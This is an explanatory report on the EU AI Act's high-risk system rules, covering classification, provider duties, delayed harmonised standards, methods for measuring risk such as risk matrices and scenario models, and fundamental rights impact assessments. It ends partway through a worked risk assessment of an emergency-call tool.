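# Safety validation and risk assessment of high-risk AI systems under EU law

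## Which AI systems does EU law call high-risk, and what must their providers show?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The Act bans a few practices and requires transparency for some other systems, so that people know, for instance, when they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI systems fall into neither group and carry few or no duties. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to systems that the Act calls high-risk.

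Those duties fall mainly on the provider, which is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An employer that buys a recruitment tool and uses it to assess applicants is a deployer and has lighter duties. Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks, test the system, judge the remaining risk acceptable and document this work so that an authority can follow it. The procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements is called conformity assessment, and for many systems the provider carries it out alone.

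Lawmakers have amended the Act once. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and partly changed which systems they cover. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk, through product safety law or through a list of sensitive uses.

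### The product route

Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, including those on lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an independent body).

A lift, for example, is a product that needs such a check. A camera system that monitors the doorway and holds the doors for someone stepping through is clearly a safety component, because it exists to prevent injury. Software that learns the building's traffic and decides which car to send to which floor is clearly not one, since its errors only make people wait longer. A model that fine-tunes where the car stops is harder to classify. Its purpose is comfort, as its provider sells it to make the ride smoother, but an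 error that leaves the car a few centimetres above the landing will eventually trip someone.

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. In their 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the first condition. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, the use that the provider specifies, is to prevent or mitigate such risks. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. However, under Article 6(1b), any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component despite these limits.

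The definition is therefore narrower, but by less than the list of exclusions suggests. The provider's description of the product settles the first test, but the second is a question of fact, and the levelling model in the lift would probably fail it. So a provider who wants to stay outside the class has to work out what happens when the component breaks, which is already a small risk assessment.

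The new Article 6(1c) also narrows the other condition, that the product needs an independent check. A check no longer counts if the product needs it only because of a risk such as interference with radio signals, unless the interference affects health and safety.

Annex I divides product laws into two sections. For products under Section A, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, which covers sectors such as aviation and motor vehicles, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and the sector's own legislation is supposed to set equivalent requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

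A vision system that halts an industrial robot's arm when a worker comes close remains high-risk, because Article 6(1) still governs its classification. The Commission must, however, add the maker's detailed duties to the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

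The amendment requires consistency with the AI Act, so on paper the level of protection stays the same. However, the Commission's mandate is to add *health and safety* requirements, while the AI Act's requirements also protect fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Some of that protection could be lost for machinery, depending on how the Commission drafts the acts.

### The listed uses

Annex III names eight areas in which an AI system is high-risk because of its use, regardless of the product it is part of. The law firm Arthur Cox lists them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The annex lists specific uses within each area. Under essential services, for example, it includes systems that evaluate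 and classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching an ambulance.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft interprets high-risk uses in recruitment broadly, for example. If a system analyses applications in a way that may restrict access to jobs, the draft treats the analysis and the filtering together as high-risk. On this reading, a provider could not claim that the analysis is only preparatory and that the filtering alone is high-risk.

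Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law. Cuatrecasas reports that the draft excludes the tools of lawyers and other legal representatives, because these people do not act on behalf of a court. Classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose rather than its technology, so much the same legal research software could be high-risk when a provider offers it to judges but not when the provider offers it to advocates.

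These examples come from draft guidelines that may still change. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and its page still lists them as a draft. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), reserves authoritative interpretation for the EU's Court of Justice. In *AI Act Update*, a law firm's briefing, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) nevertheless expect the guidelines to influence how authorities judge individual systems.

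A system can match an Annex III use and still escape. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it recognises four situations in which that holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a letter.
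- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or swaying the earlier human judgement unless a person properly reviews it. A program that shows a school where a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual habits would fit.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that somebody else will make.

An Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Most tools that score or rank job applicants therefore cannot use the exemption. The exemption also does not apply to systems that are high-risk under the product route.

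The provider decides alone whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before release, give that document to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but removed the requirement to summarise the reasoning in the database entry. The public can still see that a provider has claimed the exemption and which of the four conditions it relies on.

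### What the provider must show

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself:

- **Article 9, risk management:** run a continuous process, over the system's whole life, that finds and reduces the foreseeable risks until those that remain are acceptable.
- **Article 10, data:** train and test on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias.
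- **Article 11, technical documentation:** write up, before release, how the system works and how it meets the requirements, and keep the file current.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- **Article 13, information for deployers:** supply instructions that cover the system's abilities, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm.
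- **Article 14, human oversight:** design the system so that people can understand its output well enough to disregard it, override it or stop the system.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it throughout the system's life.

The amendment left this list mostly unchanged. Small and medium-sized companies could already submit simplified technical documentation, and the amendment extended that option to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized one. It also copied a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act, so that a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A larger change may follow for products under Section A of Annex I. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify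 where product law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases, it may limit the matching duties under the AI Act, as long as overall protection does not fall.

The requirements in these articles depend largely on words like "acceptable", "sufficiently" and "appropriate", which the articles don't define numerically. The provider has to set the numbers and justify them with two kinds of evidence, which engineers keep separate.

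Verification means confirming with evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation means confirming with evidence that it meets the needs of its intended use, in the conditions of that use. Suppose the specification for a CV filter requires it to agree with experienced recruiters on 95 per cent of a test set. Running that test is verification. The filter may pass and still be unfit for its job, perhaps because those recruiters habitually passed over people with gaps in their careers, or because the test CVs came from one country and the customers' applicants come from six. Only validation would reveal such problems. Article 9 requires both, since testing must ensure that the system complies with the requirements and performs consistently for its intended purpose.

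Verification always checks a system against written requirements. Validation is harder because it has to catch what the people who wrote those requirements overlooked.

Article 10 refers to training, *validation* and testing data sets, using "validation" in its machine-learning sense. A validation data set is data that developers hold back to tune a model while they build it. A team can have an excellent validation data set without having validated the system in the engineering sense.

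### Harmonised standards

The EU usually uses harmonised standards to turn words like "appropriate" into something an engineer can work with. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to draft a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

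That last step gives the standard its legal force. As the European Commission explains in its request for the AI standards, the law presumes that a system which conforms to a cited standard also conforms to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them. Conforming to a standard on logging, for example, creates no presumption that a system meets the accuracy requirements. Providers do not have to use a standard, but those that do not must show from first principles that their methods satisfy the Act.

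The standards for high-risk AI are far behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

By October 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, had been cited in the Official Journal. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, and the tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates its citation to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promotes it with the words "This standard changes everything", which is an exaggeration. A quality management system concerns how a company organises its work, such as who approves a design change, which records the company keeps and how it handles a complaint. Good organisation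 makes a safe system more likely, but it cannot show that a particular system is safe. Articles 9 to 15 deal with that, and no standard for them has yet been cited.

Drafts do exist. A list from Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's quality portal, includes the following, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard:

| Draft | Subject | Closest article |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
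| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

To make up time, the two organisations adopted a measure they call exceptional and temporary. Normally a draft goes out for comment in a stage called the enquiry and then to a formal vote. Under the measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well at the enquiry skips the vote, and any comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. A first edition may therefore be published with known objections unanswered. This matters because these standards will shape what counts as enough testing or oversight. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa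 Anjinho, also asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified as high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those classified under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delay is sixteen months for the first group and a year for the second.

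In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council blame the postponement on late standards and guidance, and on member states that were slow to set up supervisory authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. They reasoned that keeping the original date would have raised providers' costs by more than was justified.

The new dates in the amended Article 113 are fixed and do not depend on whether the standards are ready. According to a recital, the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time". If the risk management standard is delayed again, Article 9 will still start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, and their providers will have to work out an acceptable level of risk from the text of the Act. The rules largely do not apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date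 until their design changes significantly.

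## What does the AI Act mean by risk, and can it be measured?

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Other articles specify which harms count: those to health, safety and fundamental rights. Fundamental rights cover the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

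Providers need the Act's definition of risk when they claim the Article 6(3) exemption and when they manage risks under Article 9. The Commission needs it when adding uses to Annex III. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no method of calculation in the Act or in the Commission's guidelines, although the definition looks like a formula. The paper also showed that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable readings, and that the choice between them can change how risky a system appears.

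### The probability of what?

A probability means little until somebody specifies the event. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain. The forecaster may mean that it rained at some point on 40 per cent of similar days in the past, or that it will rain for about 40 per cent of the day, in which case rain by evening is almost certain.

The same problem arises with the camera system that holds a lift's doors open for people stepping through. Suppose the doors hit a passenger once in every million passages, and a busy lift has 100,000 passages a year. If the passages are independent, the chance that this lift hits somebody within the year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5 per cent. If the provider has sold 1,000 such lifts, it should expect about 100 hits a year, and at least one is practically certain. The probability of harm therefore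 depends on whether the event is a hit during one passage, a hit by one lift within a year, or a hit by any of the 1,000 lifts within a year. Article 3(2) does not specify which event to use.

Some harms have never happened, or happen too rarely to count. A frequentist, who treats probability as the long-run frequency of an event, might put the probability of an unobserved harm at zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior, an assumption about how probable the harm is before any data come in, and gets a figure above zero. In the lift door example, a Bayesian who at first considers every probability equally plausible, and then sees 1,000 passages without a hit, would estimate the chance of a hit at 1 in 1,002, which is about a thousand times too high. With so little data, the estimate depends largely on the prior.

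When the estimate is zero, most frequentists would also calculate an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest probability still compatible with the data. A cautious assessor can use that bound and knowingly overestimate the risk, while an assessor who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use the lower bound. Gasiola and colleagues think no single approach is right for every case and recommend estimating the risk with several.

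Fry (2025) raises a more basic objection in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, arguing, with reference to the regulation scholar Julia Black, that some AI technologies create deep uncertainty rather than risk because nobody can calculate how probable or how bad the outcomes are. This is more convincing for a harm such as a slow loss of trust in the courts than for injuries from lift doors, where a provider can count how often people pass through and how often the doors hit them. The Act uses one definition of risk for both kinds of harm, so a provider may have a well-founded probability for one harm in its assessment and little more than a guess for another.

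### Severity has no common unit

Severity is harder to measure than probability. Gasiola and colleagues give three reasons. First, some harms are intangible. For example, a person whose data leaks may suffer no visible loss but still fear its misuse. Second, the same harm affects people differently, because something like a house can be worth more to its owner than its market price. Third, a widely used system affects too many people for anyone to track every consequence.

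Even with perfect information, an assessor would need a unit for measuring harm. Economists often use money, which works well enough for damaged property but poorly for freedom of expression or the rule of law. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission stated that it could not express the effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts do sometimes award damages for violations of rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum compensates one person for one transfer, so it is a poor measure of the value of data protection.

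An alternative is an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring the distance between them. A harm at level 4 is worse than a harm at level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Ordinal scales avoid the problem of units but rule out most arithmetic.

### Multiplying, ranking and balancing

The most obvious way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. The result is the expected risk, an average of the possible harms weighted by their probability:

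Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) is its probability, s(E) is its severity, and Σ means adding up the products for all the events.

Consider an AI system that controls the pressure in a town's gas network. It has two possible failures, with severity in invented points:

| Event | Probability on a given day | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes lose heating for an hour | 5 in 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
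| An explosion kills dozens of people | 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The expected risk is 0.06, and most of it comes from the cold homes. If the provider prioritizes anything above 0.02, it will work on the heating and not on the explosion. To reverse the order, it would have to rate the explosion as more than five million times as bad as an hour without heating. Some people would accept that ratio and others would find the question absurd, but the formula can't be used without a ratio. An extreme harm can be rated a minimal risk because it is improbable, which Gasiola and colleagues call the blind spot of expected risk.

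A severity-first approach avoids this. The assessor first judges how severe each harm would be, then estimates probabilities only for harms above a set severity threshold. The assessor therefore considers the explosion however rare it is, but may drop the heating failures. A probability-first approach would discard the explosion at the start. The order of the steps can thus change the result even when everybody agrees on the severities and probabilities.

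A third option is to weigh the expected risk against the benefits of the system's purpose, and then weigh the risk reduction that regulation would achieve against its cost to providers, deployers and regulators. The Act's treatment of emotion recognition fits this reading. Article 5 bans it in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion on the worker may be just as great in those cases.

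Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. With some exceptions, Article 5 bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, regardless of how probable harm is in a given case. Annex III likewise selects uses whose effects can be severe, and Article 6(3) then lets a provider argue that the risk in its own case is low.

This is a good account of how lawmakers sorted systems into classes, but a weaker guide to Article 9, which does not prescribe an order for the provider's own analysis. A provider that only multiplies probability by severity may have chosen a poor method but has not obviously broken the law.

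That freedom lets a provider or deployer choose the interpretation that suits it, which Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking. The lift company could do this without reporting a false number. It could give the chance of a hit per passage and leave out the yearly figure. It could also run few tests, observe no accidents and report a probability of zero, or use the lower end of every estimate.

The argument is based on incentives rather than documented cases, which would be hard to find before the high-risk rules apply. Providers have an incentive to report a low score because they calculate it themselves and a lower score can spare them most of the Act's duties. Requiring estimates under several readings would make the practice harder, because an authority would be unlikely to overlook the difference between "one in a million per passage" and "100 people a year" when it sees them side by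 side.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid explicit multiplication by using a risk matrix. This is a table with bands of probability on one side and bands of severity on the other, and each cell contains a rating. A small one for physical injuries might look like this:

| Probability in a year | Fewer than 10 people injured | 10 to 99 injured | 100 or more injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
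| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

Such a table is appealing because a team can fill it in in an afternoon and a manager can read it in a minute. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of these tables and identifies several defects, most of which appear in this small example.

One problem with risk matrices is poor resolution. A 1 per cent annual chance of injuring 10 people gives 0.1 expected injuries a year, and a 10 per cent annual chance of injuring 99 gives 9.9. Both hazards rate "medium", although the second is 99 times as large as the first. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

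Matrices can also rank hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with a 9 per cent chance of injuring 9 people has 0.81 expected injuries, eight times as many as the smaller of the two "medium" hazards, yet it falls in the "low" category.

Cox showed that when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than random choice. Suppose, as an extreme case, that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A matrix splits each scale at 0.5 and rates a hazard "medium" if one value is above the split and "low" if neither is. A hazard with values of 0.4 and 0.35 then rates "low" with a product of 0.14, while one with values of 0.7 and 0.05 rates "medium" with a product of only 0.035. Every "low" hazard in this example has a higher product than every "medium" one, so a manager who trusts the ratings will get every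 comparison between the two groups wrong, while random choice would get about half of them right.

Real lists of hazards are rarely that tidy, but Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that many situations mix frequent small risks with rare large ones. A safety-related AI system would likely have the same mix, since it may make small mistakes daily and a terrible one almost never.

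Cox also argued that the ratings cannot guide spending, because they do not show how much risk a given measure would remove. He added that they depend on personal judgement, so two people may give the same hazards opposite ratings.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on this work and argues for fully quantitative assessment, with real units and with probability distributions that show the uncertainty. This is good advice for lift doors, but it is hard to follow for fundamental rights because nobody has units for measuring harm to them. Cox's objection that matrices can rank risks in the wrong order also loses its basis there, because his analysis derives the true order from numbers for frequency and severity, and severity has no number. Subjectivity becomes a more serious problem, however, since there is nothing outside the assessors' judgement to correct them.

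### Scenarios instead of fixed categories

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, think that the trouble starts before anyone fills in a table. They criticise the Act for sorting systems mainly by broad area of application, as if a system carried the same risk wherever people used it. Their alternative adapts a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and from later research on climate risk. It describes a concrete scenario through four determinants:

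- **Hazard:** the sources of possible harm, such as biased data, coding mistakes or poor supervision.
- **Exposure:** the people, goods, rights and values within reach of the hazard.
- **Vulnerability:** whatever makes those people or things more likely to suffer, such as poverty, illness or a lack of supervisory bodies.
- **Response:** existing measures that reduce the harm, including laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

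Each determinant has its own drivers, and the interactions between these drivers are a particular focus of the risk model. Some drivers add up. Others compound, as when an AI model is overfitted to unrepresentative data. Others cascade, as when an opaque model becomes unpredictable, then unmanageable, and finally a security threat.

Novelli and colleagues give the example of a tool that diagnoses skin cancer. Bias in the algorithm may lead to wrong diagnoses for some patients, and outdated liability law may leave it unclear who is responsible for the errors. Together, these problems increase the overall risk to patients. The same software would presumably be less dangerous in a hospital where a dermatologist checks every image than in a remote clinic with no specialist. A risk category based on the area of use cannot reflect that difference.

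The model also includes the risks that regulation creates, such as the lost benefits of a banned system and the dangers of whatever replaces it. A proportionality test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy is then used to weigh the competing values. The same system may fall into different risk categories in different scenarios.

Novelli and colleagues worked from drafts of the Act, and the Article 6(3) exemption in the final text addresses part of their criticism. Their model is still useful for the analysis under Article 9, because it makes a provider consider who is exposed and what already protects them, which a matrix leaves out. But it does not make risk easier to calculate, because someone still has to judge each driver and interaction, and every extra judgement is another opportunity for risk hacking.

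### Can anyone score a fundamental right?

The methods so far work best for injuries. For fundamental rights, some legal scholars doubt that scoring makes sense at all. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, whose work Gasiola and colleagues discuss, see rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do, not quantities to trade for something else. A right is supposed to prevent such trades, but once privacy has a score, a company can offset a loss of privacy against a gain in speed, or treat a grave wrong to one person as equal to a trivial inconvenience for thousands.

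The reply is that an assessor can rank interferences with a right without putting a value on the right itself. A recruitment tool that keeps CVs for a month too long interferes with data protection less than one that publishes them. The EU's Court of Justice already considers how serious an interference is when it decides whether a limit on a right is proportionate. Gasiola and colleagues also leave room for the idea of a boundary, because they hold that when a system affects the recognised core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose.

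The reply is convincing when the assessor compares interferences with the same right. It is less convincing across rights, because no obvious scale shows whether a moderate loss of privacy is worse than a slight obstacle to asylum. Courts settle such conflicts case by case, after hearing both sides. A ranking also can't be used in the expected-risk formula, which requires knowing how much worse one interference is than another. Ranking interferences can therefore support a severity-first analysis, but it cannot produce a single total for the whole system.

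### The deployer's assessment

Article 9 requires providers to consider fundamental rights. But a provider often knows little about how a particular town hall or school will use its product, so Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment. Like the other rules for Annex III systems, this duty applies from 2 December 2027.

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), sets out who must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, if they use an Annex III system outside critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary private company that uses AI to screen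 job applicants is therefore generally exempt, although the system's provider must still assess it.

The deployer completes the assessment before it starts using the system and updates it when something changes. It must describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people whom the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm;
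- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures it will take if the risks materialise.

The deployer may reuse earlier work, including the provider's assessments and the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing of personal data. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on the market, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. A summary goes into the public EU database, except in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

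*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the template. The list above supports that criticism, since deployers must provide descriptions but need not rate the risks or explain why they are worth taking.

Several organisations have tried to fill the gap. FRA suggests four steps: describe the system, identify the people it may affect, examine and reduce the effect on each relevant right, and make a final judgement. Every assessment should cover privacy and data protection, equality, and the right to an effective remedy. In the final step, the organisation asks whether it needs to interfere with these rights and whether the benefits justify the risk, including when compared with ways of reaching the same goal without AI. *A Guide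 to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers deployers a five-phase method and warns them against turning the assessment into a checklist.

### A Commission method without totals

The Commission's research directorate gave the most detailed answer to the scoring problem in a May 2026 note for researchers applying for EU funding for projects that use AI. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote the note. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes its method in the trade publication PPC Land. Mantelero's earlier paper, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), traced the origins of the Article 27 duty and proposed the main elements of a template.

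Under the method, the researcher rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it is and how hard it is to remedy. The researcher does not use numerical scores or average the ratings across rights.

The ban on averaging matters because an average can hide a serious risk. Suppose a system for awarding social benefits is rated low risk for privacy and data protection, medium for access to a remedy and very high for discrimination. If the levels counted as 1 to 4, the average would be 2, or "medium", which would hide the very high rating for discrimination. With separate ratings, a low risk to privacy cannot offset a very high risk of discrimination.

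The method still relies on subjective judgment. Two researchers may disagree on whether a harm is "high" or "very high", which was one of Cox's complaints about matrices. The note also has limited authority. According to Rijo, it carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance, and it cites only the original AI Act, not the 2026 amendment. Under the note, however, ethics reviewers should request an assessment if a proposal lacks one, so researchers who want EU funding have a practical reason to follow it.

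The note also explains why a data protection assessment is not enough. On paper such an assessment covers other rights too, but the note argues that they get little attention in practice. In an interview about a similar model for Catalonia, Mantelero told APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, that very few experts can carry out these assessments and that data protection officers are the most suitable people to do so, with the right training. Yet these are presumably the same people whose assessments tend to overlook other rights, so their suitability depends heavily on that training.

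### How organisations assess rights in practice

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden to find out what organisations were doing in practice. It spoke to 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 organisations that were both, and 12 experts. The interviews covered systems in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA also gathered the views of 18 members of the public in interviews or small focus groups.

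None of the providers or deployers in FRA's sample assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also checked for bias, and awareness of discrimination had grown since an earlier FRA study in 2020. The sample is small and not representative, and FRA had trouble finding people willing to talk. The Act had also only just become law, so its high-risk rules were not yet binding.

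Much of the work was informal. A provider in the employment field said its staff held regular discussions that "operated as a risk management system" but were not called one. A deployer in the same field measured bias by gender and age but did not change any of its procedures afterwards.

Few respondents looked beyond privacy and discrimination. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. One provider of a system that detects asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, although it later conceded that the evidence might influence the decision. An expert warned that if the system gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. A scale or formula for measuring risk would not have helped this provider, because it had not thought of the harm.

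The interviews also suggest that risk hacking could easily happen, even without bad intentions. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed on whether it was high-risk. One deployer in the employment sector had learned to choose a bias measure that was easy to explain, and admitted that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories".

Respondents relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA warns that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, since people tend to trust a system's output too much and have biases of their own. Many respondents asked for templates, training and worked examples. Templates alone may not be enough. FRA cites a Dutch pilot in which some government bodies lacked the expertise to complete an existing fundamental rights assessment.

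## How is a risk assessment carried out?

Article 9 requires every provider to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate and evaluate them, evaluate any further risks that appear once the system is in use, and adopt measures to control them. It does not explain how to do this, and the most detailed instructions are in the draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them decide what level is acceptable. The analysis then starts with the system's intended purpose and ends with the risk that remains after all controls are in place.

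The draft may still change. The German standards body DIN's notice, *AI Risk Management* (2026), invited comments until 11 November 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives a publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before Article 9 starts to apply to Annex III systems. The quality management standard, EN 18286, failed its public enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

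In the meantime, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking compliance with Article 9 against existing international standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. These standards offer useful techniques but were written for a different purpose. The European Commission's slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) criticise ISO/IEC 23894 for defining risk differently from the Act and for focusing on the organisation. A company can reduce its own risk by buying insurance against lawsuits, but this does not protect the people its system injures. The European draft expressly excludes risks to organisations.

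### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The following example and its figures are invented. A tool listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient needs chest compressions within minutes. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest and talk the caller through the compressions. The emergency service takes 400,000 calls a year. Of these, 4,000 concern a cardiac arrest: 3,600 from native speakers of the local language and 400 from people who speak it as a second language.

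The assessment starts with the tool's intended purpose. Under Article 3(12), this includes the uses the provider describes in its sales materials as well as in the instructions for use. If the brochure promises help "for every caller", the provider cannot later argue that it meant the tool only for native speakers.

The stated purpose also affects which other laws apply. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that classify emergency calls, but it may also be a medical device because it helps detect a life-threatening condition. Its provider would then have to manage risk under the EU's medical device rules too, and Article 9(10) allows the two processes to be combined. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, explains what the AI Act adds to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.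 ISO 14971 concentrates on physical safety, so the provider would have to extend its analysis to fundamental rights.

Next, the provider considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. According to a note in prEN 18228, misuse can be unintentional. For example, a dispatcher who takes the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart is beating is unintentionally misusing the tool if the provider intended only the alerts to carry information. A manager might also use the tool to justify shorter training for new dispatchers.

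The Act does not make clear whether a provider must reduce the risk of misuse. Article 9(2) mentions misuse under the estimation and evaluation of risks but not under their identification, and it directs control measures at the identified risks. Read literally, it would require a provider to estimate the risk of misuse but not to reduce it. However, Article 9(5) calls for reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under all of Article 9(2), which suggests that the provider must reduce this risk too. The draft standard is clearer because it includes foreseeable misuse in risk identification.

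### From hazard to harm

The draft distinguishes several ideas that everyday language treats as the same. A harm is an injury or damage to people's health, or an interference with their fundamental rights. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A risk scenario connects them by describing how events could unfold. The draft's definitions also appear in a companion draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

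For the emergency-call tool, one such chain could look like this:

| Step | Emergency-call tool |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool gives no alert during a call about a cardiac arrest. |
| Risk scenario | The caller describes the patient's gasping in unusual words. The tool learned mostly from native speakers and does not recognise the description. The dispatcher finds the silence reassuring and asks about other symptoms. |
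| Hazardous situation | A patient in cardiac arrest gets no chest compressions because nobody has told the caller to start. |
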